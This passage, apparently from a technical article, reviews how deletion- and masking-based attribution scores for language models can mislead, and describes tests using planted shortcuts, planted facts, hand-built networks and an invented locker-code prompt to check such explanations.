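LENS also reports the list's coverage, which is the share of cases with the same verdict that contain at least one listed set. Keeping all, some or none of the message's words gives 16 versions, and the model flags seven of them. Four of those contain "invoice, overdue", so this set alone covers 57%. The two sets together cover all seven. Watson and colleagues call this share the probability of necessity, though it measures how often a listed set is present when the verdict occurs, not the effect of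 removing it.

Such a list is the most useful form for someone who wants to contest or avoid a decision. The sender of the message can see from it that deleting "invoice" won't help, because the other reason remains, and that at least one word from each pair has to go. Watson and colleagues point out that a Shapley value is a word's average contribution to the sufficiency of a random set, so it summarises the information in the list only indirectly.

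In one test, a classifier wrongly rated "read book forget movie" as positive. The replacement word was "plate", because the classifier also rated the usual symbol for unknown words as positive. "Read", "forget" and "movie" together were enough for the positive rating, and replacing any one of them made it negative. "Book" was neither needed nor part of the sufficient set.

Another of their examples shows that a set of words can be enough by itself but not when other words are restored. The classifier rated "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. With every other word replaced by the unknown-word symbol, "choose" was enough for a negative rating. But replacing only "even" in the full sentence made the rating positive, although "choose" was still there. As with "did" in the question about Tesla, we learn little about how the classifier treats the original text from knowing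 that a word is enough in a nearly empty one.

The search also has to try every combination of features, which is impossible for a long prompt. Watson and colleagues consider this less of a drawback than it seems, since people can't make much use of a long list of reasons. They recommend using larger units as features. For spam emails, they used whole fields such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence, which left ten features and about a thousand combinations.

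## Gapped text the model was not trained to read

Most of the errors described so far give an important word too low a score. Deletion can also give an unimportant word too high a score, because the model may be reacting to the gap left in the text rather than to the loss of the word.

### The case of "and"

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one case, the small open model Qwen-3.5-4B had written "While they are not a", and its top prediction for the next word was "complete" (14.4% probability). Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered this to 8.5%, and "significant", at 12.1%, became the top prediction. When asked whether deleting "and" would change the next word, the same model answered that it would not.

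The leave-one-out score of "and" is log 0.144 − log 0.085 = 0.53, which is below the 0.69 that Cohen-Wang and colleagues require to call a sentence relevant. The top prediction changed because two candidates were nearly tied.

Jiang and colleagues tested two Qwen models and two Gemma models on 100 questions each from GSM8K (school arithmetic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions). For each word in a chain of thought, they deleted the earlier words one at a time and compared the model's predictions with and without each one. They call an earlier word a pivot word if deleting it changes the top prediction and either the old or the new top prediction is the word the model wrote. They then marked the pivot word in the text and asked the model whether deleting it would change the next word.

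The Qwen models answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of their pivot words, depending on the model and benchmark, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. In a similar experiment, which deleted words from the prompt and measured the effect on the whole response, the models denied the influence of 9.1% to 68.0% of the words that had a substantial effect. But the question in that experiment came with guidance that words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the answers.

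To check whether the pivot words were irrelevant, three of the paper's co-authors labelled 150 that Qwen-3.5-4B had identified as not influential. They judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning step. Each word got only one label, and there is no comparison rate because the sample contained no words that the model had identified as influential. The result is still believable, since few people would say that an argument depends on "and". However, a word can be superfluous to the argument but necessary for the grammar of the sentence.

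### The word, the grammar or the position

Deleting "and" removes the word, may make the sentence ungrammatical, and shifts every later token one position earlier. The shift matters because a token's position affects how a language model processes it. The edits below, on an invented sentence, would help separate these effects.

| Edit | Result | "And" removed | Grammar broken | Later words shifted |
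|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "and" | The pills are cheap safe. | yes | yes | yes |
| Hide "and" but keep the position numbers | The pills are cheap ___ safe. | yes | yes | no |
| Replace "and" with "but" | The pills are cheap but safe. | yes | no | no |
| Swap two other words | The pills cheap are and safe. | no | yes | no |
| Add a word | The pills are quite cheap and safe. | no | no | yes |

If replacing "and" with several different connectives has about the same effect as deleting it, the word itself probably matters. But there is no reason to single out "and" if swapping or adding other words has the same effect.

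Jiang and colleagues partly control for position but not for grammar. They acknowledge that deleting a word shifts all later tokens, so when they suppress a word and have the model answer again, they leave the word in place and set its keys and values (the stored numbers through which later tokens get information from it) to zero. They also tried zeroing instead of deletion when searching for influential prompt words on GSM8K. The two methods selected the same word on 90.3% of questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

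This suggests that the position shift seldom determines which prompt word the method selects. But the check didn't cover words within a chain of thought, such as the "and" in the main example. The Gemma figure may also be weaker evidence than it looks. The method found a word to suppress on only 15.9% of GSM8K questions for that model, so most of the agreement could come from questions where neither version selected anything. Zeroing also doesn't reliably remove a word's influence, because later words in the prompt may already carry information about it.

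Some evidence suggests that the scores measure more than damage to the text. On two models and two benchmarks, suppressing the highest-scoring prompt word that the model considered irrelevant raised accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Suppressing another word it considered irrelevant, chosen at random, raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. If the scores reflected only broken grammar and shifted positions, the choice of word should have made little difference.

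These words may have been relevant, though. Many of them, such as "sentences" and, for some models, "concise" or "short", came from the instructions on how to answer. Without an instruction to be brief, a model may reason at greater length and make fewer mistakes.

### What the score measures on unfamiliar text

An input is out-of-distribution for a model if it is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. A common objection to deletion is that, on such inputs, nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak because, for a given trained model, replacing a word clearly caused the prediction to change. A model trained on such text might have reacted differently, but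 it would not be the model being explained.

Their own objection is that people expect a score to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence, but on unfamiliar text the score also reflects accidents such as the model's random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the developers' settings. The training data does little to determine the model's output on such text, so these accidents affect it more.

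Their example is a BERT model trained to rate single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask symbol leaves only that symbol as input, and it never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose we train two copies of the model that differ only in their random seed.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that "wonderful" is positive | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability that "awful" is negative | 0.98 | 0.98 |
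| Probability that the mask symbol is positive | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Score of "wonderful" | 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 | 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 |
| Score of "awful" | 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 | 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 |

The copies agree on every real word, but "awful" seems far more important than "wonderful" in copy A and far less important in copy B. All four scores are correct measurements. The differences between the copies come entirely from how each treats the mask symbol.

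Similarly, deleting "and" did change Qwen's top prediction, but the change may not reflect anything Qwen learned about "and". Training several copies of Qwen from different seeds and repeating the deletion would help settle this, but it would be very expensive.

The problem is probably small for most single deletions, since deleting one word did little damage in Pham and colleagues' experiments. But Jiang and colleagues test very many deletions and keep those that change the top prediction. A 200-word chain of thought has 19,900 pairs of an earlier and a later word. If deletions changed the prediction by accident for only one pair in 200, that would still produce about 100 pivot words. The denial rates are shares of the pivot words, so they don't show how rare such changes are.

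### Training a classifier on masked text

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on gapped text. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of each example to the training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. On text with missing words, classifiers trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

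Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of replacing words in the input to ordinary classifiers, removing random words and measuring the loss of accuracy. Using the mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to a word reduced accuracy the least. Deleting words was up to 4.7 points worse than the best option on film reviews, and setting a word's vector to zero was up to 10.5 points worse. Filling the gaps with fluent text from another model was often more than 10 points worse.

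Accuracy is a poor guide to how unfamiliar the text is for that last replacement. Fluent text should be the most familiar, but a fill-in can turn praise into criticism, and a classifier that correctly rates the new sentence then counts as wrong. Among the other four replacements, the differences almost disappeared after Counterfactual Training.

The training also lowered the comprehensiveness of explanations, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the selected words are removed. On a set of yes/no questions, random search (trying many selections and keeping the best) reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 on ordinary classifiers but only 31.6 on the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues think odd remnants that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find for an ordinary model, much as input reduction found "did". But some of the drop may reflect a real change in the model,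 because a classifier trained on texts cut to a tenth of their words may have learned to use more of the available evidence, so that losing any few words matters less.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed the idea further and tested whether masked text becomes ordinary input for the model. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of the examples in each batch intact. In the other half, the share of masked tokens varies at random between 0% and 100%. They applied this to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 16 classification datasets. Masked fine-tuning didn't lower accuracy on intact text, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two sets of artificial stories.

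The first of two checks masks every token, leaving only the length of the text. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer. Ordinary classifiers did worse, while those with masked fine-tuning reached that level.

The second check is whether masked text produces unusual internal values in the model. Madsen and colleagues recorded the usual range of these values on randomly masked validation texts. Because an explanation removes particular words rather than random ones, they then tested whether texts masked according to an explanation produced values outside that range. After masked fine-tuning, the test consistently found nothing unusual, except on a few datasets when every token was masked. After ordinary fine-tuning, it usually found values outside the range. A test like this can detect unfamiliar input, but passing it doesn't prove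 that the model is familiar with the input.

They then compared explanation methods by masking the highest-scoring tokens step by step, recalculating the scores each time, and measuring how much faster performance fell than with random masking. The table shows the area between the two curves, in percent, where higher is better.

| Method | Film reviews | Artificial stories (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
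| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |

Beam search looks for the masking order that lowers performance most, so it optimizes the test score directly. Leave-one-out also has an advantage, because it masks tokens just as the test does. Pham and colleagues showed that this kind of match can strongly favour a method. Gradient size is at a disadvantage because it doesn't distinguish words that support the model's answer from words that oppose it.

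Madsen and colleagues say that masked fine-tuning makes masking-based explanations more faithful, but they don't directly compare it with ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that such a comparison would be invalid because the faithfulness test relies on masking. Their theoretical argument is reasonable, but the size of the improvement remains unknown.

### Models that write from left to right

RoBERTa is a convenient starting point because it was originally trained to fill in mask symbols. Most chatbots run on models trained to predict the next token from the complete text before it, and these models usually have no symbol for a missing word. Madsen and colleagues suggest introducing one through further training, or telling the model in the prompt that some of the text is redacted. They expect this to be harder than for RoBERTa and leave it to future work.

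An earlier experiment shows that further training can help. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, start from what a left-to-right model should predict when a word is missing. If it sees the first word but not the second, its prediction for the third should be an average over every possible second word k:

p(third | first) = Σ f(third | first, second = k) × f(second = k | first)

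Here f is the model's prediction from complete text. Leaving out the second word gives this average only if the model has learned to handle text with gaps.

Vafa and colleagues demonstrated the difference on strings of 17 random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by whichever digit is more common. Suppose a model is given only three of the digits, all of them 1. The majority is 1 in about 79% of such strings, so the model should give 1 that probability. They trained two models that did equally well on complete strings. The one trained without gaps did not account for the uncertainty about the missing digits, while the one trained with random gaps gave roughly the right probabilities.

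When GPT-2's only input was the word "the" in any position but the first, it predicted another "the" as the most likely next word. Fine-tuning with randomly dropped words mostly fixed this error without worsening its predictions on complete text.

GPT-2's mistake also complicates the controls for "and". Vafa and colleagues gave "the" the position number it would have had in a longer text. Keeping the original position numbers after removing a word prevents later words from shifting, but the gap in the numbering can itself be unfamiliar to the model. GPT-2 is an old model and this input was extreme, so a single missing number may affect a newer model much less.

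### A definition that requires familiar edits

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of a specified set of edits, such as masking, within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires that the model's training included such edits or otherwise prepared the model for them.

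The score of "and" satisfies agreement because it is the measured effect of deleting the word. It fails validity unless Qwen's training prepared it for missing words. Whether it did is hard to judge, because ordinary web text contains typing errors, headlines and notes with missing words. The definition works best when developers choose the edits in advance and train the model on them. It also defines faithfulness relative to those edits, so a score can be faithful for masking but not for deletion.

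Guide Labs built the text generator Steerling-8B to meet this definition. It was trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so the mask symbol represents missing information. It writes in blocks, reading earlier blocks from left to right but filling in the tokens within a block in any order. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

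However, Steerling's input scores don't fully meet the definition. They come from Integrated Gradients, which gradually moves each token's vector from the mask symbol to the actual word. The model was trained on the mask and the word but not on the mixtures between them, although Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe the path as passing through states that the model was trained on. Replacing the word with the mask and measuring the change would avoid this problem. The paper's four interpretability measures all concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't test the input scores.

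A model trained on masked text can still be disturbed by masks. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tests LLaDA, another model that learned by restoring masked text, and reports that adding extra mask symbols to the input lowered performance by up to 23 percentage points for the base version and 27 for the version trained to follow instructions. Adding dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. On a second model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects. The masks in these tests were added to the text and didn't replace words, so the drops don't measure errors in explanation scores.

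### Explaining a different model

The objection to the remove-and-retrain test is that the retrained model is not the one whose answer needed explaining. The same objection seems to apply to all these remedies. Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning avoid it if the developer deploys the retrained model, because the model being explained is then the one that gives the answers.

The objection is decisive if people keep using the original. Two models with similar accuracy don't necessarily rely on the same words. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, but comprehensiveness scores changed a great deal. An explanation from a retrained copy of Qwen-3.5-4B could be faithful to the copy and still be wrong about why the original wrote "complete".

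Someone who can't retrain the model can still compare several edits to the same text. If adding "quite" or swapping two unrelated words also changes the answer from "complete" to "significant", the near tie between those two candidates explains the change better than "and" does.

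## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Testing a masking-based explanation with more masking partly repeats the original measurement and relies on the same idea of influence. As *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) states it, tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially affect what it writes. By that standard, a sentence has no influence if another sentence states the same fact, and a second round of masking will give the same result.

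Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) accept this consequence in *Did the Model Use That?*, which studies whether models can tell users which supplied information changed an answer. They count a suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when it sees the suggestion, but in at most one of four attempts without it. A suggestion that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway therefore counts as not influential. This suits their purpose, but such labels can't show whether a removal score has missed something.

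An independent test of masking-based explanations needs a correct explanation that doesn't come from masking. Researchers can get one by planting the words that decide the answer, or by using a model whose rule they already know.

### Scores that rise when more text stays

Tests based on masking can also favour a method for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found such a bias in a test called Soft-NS. The test converts each word's score to a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the word with that probability. It blanks the other words by setting their vectors to zero. If the scores are good, the model's predictions should stay close to the original ones:

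Soft-NS = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or 0 if this is negative

Here D is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities for the full text and for the thinned text, and D₀ is the same distance when every word is blank.

A method that gives many words high scores keeps more of the text, so it tends to get a better result. The table shows some results for a Llama model on film reviews.

| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Soft-NS (high is good) |
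|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers did better than six of the seven methods in this comparison. The exception was Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which kept three times as many words as DeepLIFT.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same share of words, π, on average. They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score becomes π. Suppose four words score 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01. Without the correction, the test would keep 1.34 words on average. For π = 0.5, α is ½, which turns the scores into 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so the test keeps two words on average. The ranking of the words doesn't change. They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

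With the correction, random numbers had the lowest average on both models. But on the companion test, which removes high-scoring words, random numbers still beat three of eight methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan observe that the methods do better than random only when π is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the tasks require a lot of context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order, because the right order isn't known.

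### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, obtained a known order by planting the deciding words. Their experiments used text classifiers that are now old, but the protocol is still a good model for such tests. It has six steps:

1. Choose a shortcut, a simple rule by which certain words determine the label.
2. Take texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut's tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the rule. Add these texts to the original training data, and make a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
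3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data. They should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Have each explanation method rank the words of the test texts.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

They used three kinds of shortcut, built from tokens that don't occur in the original data.

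| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1" sets the label only if a third special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | "#0" before "#1" means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1 |

For the second and third kinds, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so the model's inputs included texts where these tokens had no effect on the label.

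The check in step 4 compares the two models on the texts with shortcuts. The rule sets the labels regardless of the review's content, so a model that only judges the review should be right half the time. The models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, and those trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models trained on the mixed data had learned the shortcut in addition to the normal task.

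The main measure is precision, the share of the top k words that are planted tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If a method always ranks one token of a pair first and the other tenth, its precision is 0.5. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list one must read to find all the planted tokens, which is 10 in this example.

The table shows precision averaged over two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Gradient size measures how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector.

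| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME, unknown-word symbol | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT | LIME, deletion | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | LIME, unknown-word symbol | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM | LIME, deletion | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | Gradient size | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
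| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

LIME, the only masking-based method in the test, nearly always found a single planted token but often missed one of a pair. With the token-in-context shortcut on long film reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT but a mean rank of 97. These averages imply that when LIME missed a token, it was on average about 200 words down the ranked list, which is no better than chance.

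For BERT, replacing tokens with the unknown-word symbol worked better on average than deleting them, and usually better than replacing them with the mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's training on the task included the unknown-word symbol but not the mask symbol. On the Wikipedia comments, increasing the number of masked versions from 100 to 1,000 raised LIME's precision for a single token in BERT from 0.67 to 0.98.

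Gradient size did best for BERT here but came last in the masking test that Madsen and colleagues ran on RoBERTa. The tasks differ, and gradient size loses nothing here by ignoring the direction of a word's effect, because a planted token always supports the label. Still, someone choosing a method for a BERT-like model would draw opposite conclusions about gradient size from the two tests.

Bastings and colleagues did not test leave-one-out, which could have trouble even with a single token. A review's own sentiment agrees with the planted label about half the time, and in those cases deleting the token might leave the answer unchanged. When they repeated their experiments using only texts whose original label contradicted the planted one, the methods they did test got very similar results.

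### Planted sentences in long prompts

For models that write answers, researchers can plant facts in the prompt without training the model. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ten such tasks with Qwen3-8B. In six of them, the prompt contains sentences that each assign a value to a key, hidden among distractors, and the model has to report the values of two, four or eight keys, or all the values of one key. In the other four, the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments through up to ten steps. The assignments are arbitrary, so a correct answer has to come from the prompt, and the planted sentences are the right explanation.

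DeltaTrace masks all the tokens under study at once, measures how much less likely the original response becomes, and divides this change among the tokens by working backward through the network. Liang and colleagues compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method that also uses the model's internals. On the six key-value tasks, the top-ranked 10% of tokens from DeltaTrace contained 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the planted evidence than those from FlashTrace.

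On three of these tasks, a deletion test called RISE favoured FlashTrace instead.

| Keys the model must report | RISE, FlashTrace (low is good) | RISE, DeltaTrace | Recovered more planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.072 | DeltaTrace |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.145 | DeltaTrace |
| 8 | 0.352 | 0.429 | DeltaTrace |

The researchers developed one of the two methods, so another group should repeat the comparison. But their deletion results on these tasks count against their method, which makes the disagreement between the tests more believable.

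Recovery within a fixed budget of tokens is also a poor measure of how precise an explanation is. If a method highlights 20 characters that include a planted 10-character code, recall is 1, although half of the highlighted text is irrelevant. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which traces answers to planted passages in retrieved documents, uses two stricter measures. F1, which combines recall with the share of the highlight that is correct, is 0.67 in this example. Intersection over union, which divides the overlap by the number of characters in either the code or the highlight, is 0.5.

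The number of planted facts also varies between tests. *TracLLM* (2025) reports results for one planted statement and for several. These tests resemble the case of repeated facts that Yuan and colleagues studied only if some of the statements express the same fact.

### Networks built by hand

A planted fact fixes what the model has to read, but we still don't know how the model uses it. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed that uncertainty by setting every weight of several small networks by hand. Hao masked a letter by replacing its vector with zeros.

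One network detects whether a string has more a's than b's by adding a fixed amount to a counter for each a and subtracting the same amount for each b. For "aaabb", each a should therefore get the same positive score, and each b a negative score of equal size. Hao's settings give 0.43 for each a and −0.30 for each b. The signs are right, but the sizes differ because the output flattens as the counter grows.

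Another task is to detect whether a string contains an "a" followed later by a "b", or one of three similar pairs ("b" then "c", "c" then "d", "d" then "c"). Hao built two networks that give the same answer for every string. One counts the letters and pairs. The other simulates an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads each letter. In "aacb", the answer depends on the "b" and on having at least one "a" before it.

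| Letter in "aacb" | Does deleting it change the verdict? | Masking score, counting network | Masking score, automaton network |
|---|---|---|---|
| first a | no | 0 | 0 |
| second a | no | 0 | not 0 |
| c | no | 0 | not 0 |
| b | yes | positive | not 0 |

The two a's get zeros in the counting network because masking one copy leaves the other in place. The automaton network's errors arise because a zero vector resets it to its starting state, erasing the effect of every earlier letter. When the c is masked, the output depends only on the final b, so it changes even though the c is irrelevant. Deleting the c would have avoided this, because both networks would then have processed the same shortened string.

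In a third task, a network has to predict the next closing bracket, so the last unclosed bracket should score highest. Masking scored it highest in some strings but not in others.

Hao also ran a deletion test on the two pair-detecting networks. The test removes the highest-scoring letter, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the string contains none of the pairs. Masking scores required removing 61.8% of the string for the counting network and 52.6% for the automaton network, compared with 42.7% for the best possible order and 96.1% for a random order. Masking therefore did slightly better on the automaton network, where it wrongly marks the c. Integrated Gradients came close to the best result for the counting network (47.5%) but was hardly better than random for the automaton network (94.9%), even though the two networks always give the same answer.

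### Networks trained on artificial grammars

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to separate correct strings of an artificial language from strings with a small error. The networks reached 100% accuracy, which Jumelet and Zuidema argue is possible only by relying on the grammar. They then tested whether methods that score pairs of symbols could recover that grammar.

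In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest don't matter, so the correct explanation is an interaction between those two symbols. The score is the average rank of the correct pair, scaled so that 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's joint term over different sets of visible symbols, scored 0.70 when zero vectors replaced the masked symbols and 1.00 when the replacements came from other strings, whether correct or incorrect.

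The second language consists of properly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". Here the method should link each opening bracket to the bracket that closes it. The table includes Archipelago, which scores a pair by masking everything except that pair.

| What replaces a masked bracket | Shapley interaction index | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.555 | 0.466 |
| The same bracket in the other shape | 1.000 | 0.528 |
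| A random bracket, ignoring the rest of the string | 0.876 | not reported |
| Brackets that fit the visible ones | 0.989 | not reported |

With zero vectors, the index was barely better than chance on a network that had learned the rule perfectly. Changing the shape of the bracket worked because the grammar requires paired brackets to have the same shape. Suppose the output is 1 for a correct string and 0 for an incorrect one, and all the other brackets are in place. Changing one bracket of a matched pair breaks the string, but changing both keeps it correct, so the joint term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets from different pairs, changing either or both breaks the string, so the joint term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

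Someone who didn't already know the grammar would have had no reason to choose this replacement. Sampling brackets that fit the visible ones did nearly as well. This requires only a good model of the language, which is easy to get for brackets but much harder for English.

On the first language, Archipelago scored 1.00 when replacements came from incorrect strings, but only 0.24 when they came from correct ones. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that it consistently fails to find the correct interactions is therefore too strong for that language.

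### A test with an invented code

The following test for a generative model is an illustration, and nobody has run it in this form. Each prompt gives a locker's four-digit code, which is random so that the model can't know it from training. The prompt also contains an unrelated sentence, "The code for the boiler room is 2863." The model has to answer with only the locker's code.

Suppose the model gives the right code a probability of 0.98 when the prompt determines it, and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible codes. With no information about the code, the right one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the leave-one-out score is log 0.98 − log 0.0001 = 9.2.

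| Version | Sentences about the locker | Correct explanation | Expected leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated once | "The code for locker 12 is 7419." | The sentence is needed and enough | 9.2 |
| Stated twice | "The code for locker 12 is 7419." "To open locker 12, enter 7419." | Either is enough, neither is needed | 0 and 0 |
| Split into halves | "The code for locker 12 starts with 74." "The code for locker 12 ends with 19." | Both are needed | 4.6 and 4.6 |
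| Split into a link and a value | "Locker 12 has the same code as the bicycle shed." "The code for the bicycle shed is 7419." | Both are needed | 0.7 and 9.2 |

Masking both sentences about the locker should give a score of 9.2 in any of the last three versions. The boiler room should score about 0 in every version. If the locker's code is missing and the model gives the boiler room's code instead of guessing, the scores of 9.2 would be higher.

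The two split versions show how much a score depends on what the model can still guess. Without one half of the code, the model has 100 codes to choose from, so each half's sentence scores log 0.98 − log 0.01 = 4.6. The two scores add up to the joint effect, so the sentences don't interact on this scale. If the output is instead measured as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each sentence scores 1 and so does the pair, as under the AND instruction.

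Without the link, the prompt still contains two codes, and the model has an even chance of picking the right one. The link therefore scores only 0.7, although the answer depends on it as much as on the other sentence. With ten codes in the prompt, the link would score 2.3. An experimenter who expected equal scores would wrongly blame the explanation method.

A code that the model must reproduce letter for letter has no synonym, so the test needs a separate version that uses an ordinary word. The prompt could be "The code word for locker 12 is sofa", followed by one of two questions.

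| In place of "sofa" | "What is the code word?" | "Is the code word a piece of furniture?" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (deletion) | high score | uncertain |
| couch | high score | about 0 |
| frog | high score | high score |

As with the earlier questions about a sofa, a method needs both replacements to tell the two questions apart.

Before scoring any method, the experimenter should check that the model answers correctly with the full prompt and fails without the sentences about the locker. Because the four-digit code is random, even one correct answer in a hundred trials without those sentences would suggest that the code is still visible somewhere. Replacing 7419 with another code, as in value substitution, should make the model answer with the new code.

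Without the unrelated sentence, a method could pass by highlighting any sentence about a code. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it tests methods for tracing answers to training documents. It trains models on invented facts and adds one distractor for every document that supports a fact. The distractors have the same format as the test questions but contain nothing relevant to them.

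The model's own text can also spoil the test. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that words a model has already written are both output and input. If the model writes "The note gives 7419, so the answer is 7419", it can copy the second 7419 from the first rather than from the note, so the experimenter should score the code where it first appears.

The experimenter also has to decide in advance what counts as success. If the prompt states the code twice and a method gives both sentences a score of zero, that result should pass a test of which sentences were needed but fail a test of whether the code came from the prompt. A hundred prompts per version, each with new digits and a new sentence order, would be enough for a rough comparison. If a method succeeds on 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 84% to 96%.

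### How far the results carry

Planted rules may be easier to find than natural ones. The special tokens that Bastings and colleagues used never occurred in the original data and predicted the label perfectly, whereas most words in a review are weak evidence. The researchers defend simple shortcuts as realistic, citing findings that sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". That defence is fair for this kind of rule, but they acknowledge that word scores don't reveal a model's logic, so a test with planted words can't show whether a method would help with a more abstract rule.

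A model may also use the planted rule alongside other evidence. Accuracy near 100% shows that the classifier follows the shortcut when it conflicts with the review. When they agree, the classifier could be using both, and an explanation that ranks "wonderful" next to the planted token might be correct even though the test counts it as an error. An invented code avoids this problem, but only because nothing else in the prompt is relevant to the answer, which is rarely true of ordinary questions.

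A method that does well on one kind of test may also do poorly on another. Gradient × input found every single planted token in the LSTM trained on long film reviews, but its precision was only 0.35 with the token-in-context shortcut on the same data. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a Llama model. Several methods were competitive when one passage held the answer, but all except the paper's own did much worse when a review's sentiment was spread over many words. That comparison is weaker evidence because it used masking.

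Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether their results hold for English, using a RoBERTa model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. Nobody knows that model's rule, so they assumed that each word should interact most with the word it depends on grammatically. The zero vector had been the worst replacement for the index on brackets, but here it gave the index its best result (0.746, against 0.668 to 0.714 for the other replacements). Without knowing the right answer, we can't tell whether the bracket results don't apply to English or RoBERTa uses grammatical dependencies less than they assumed.
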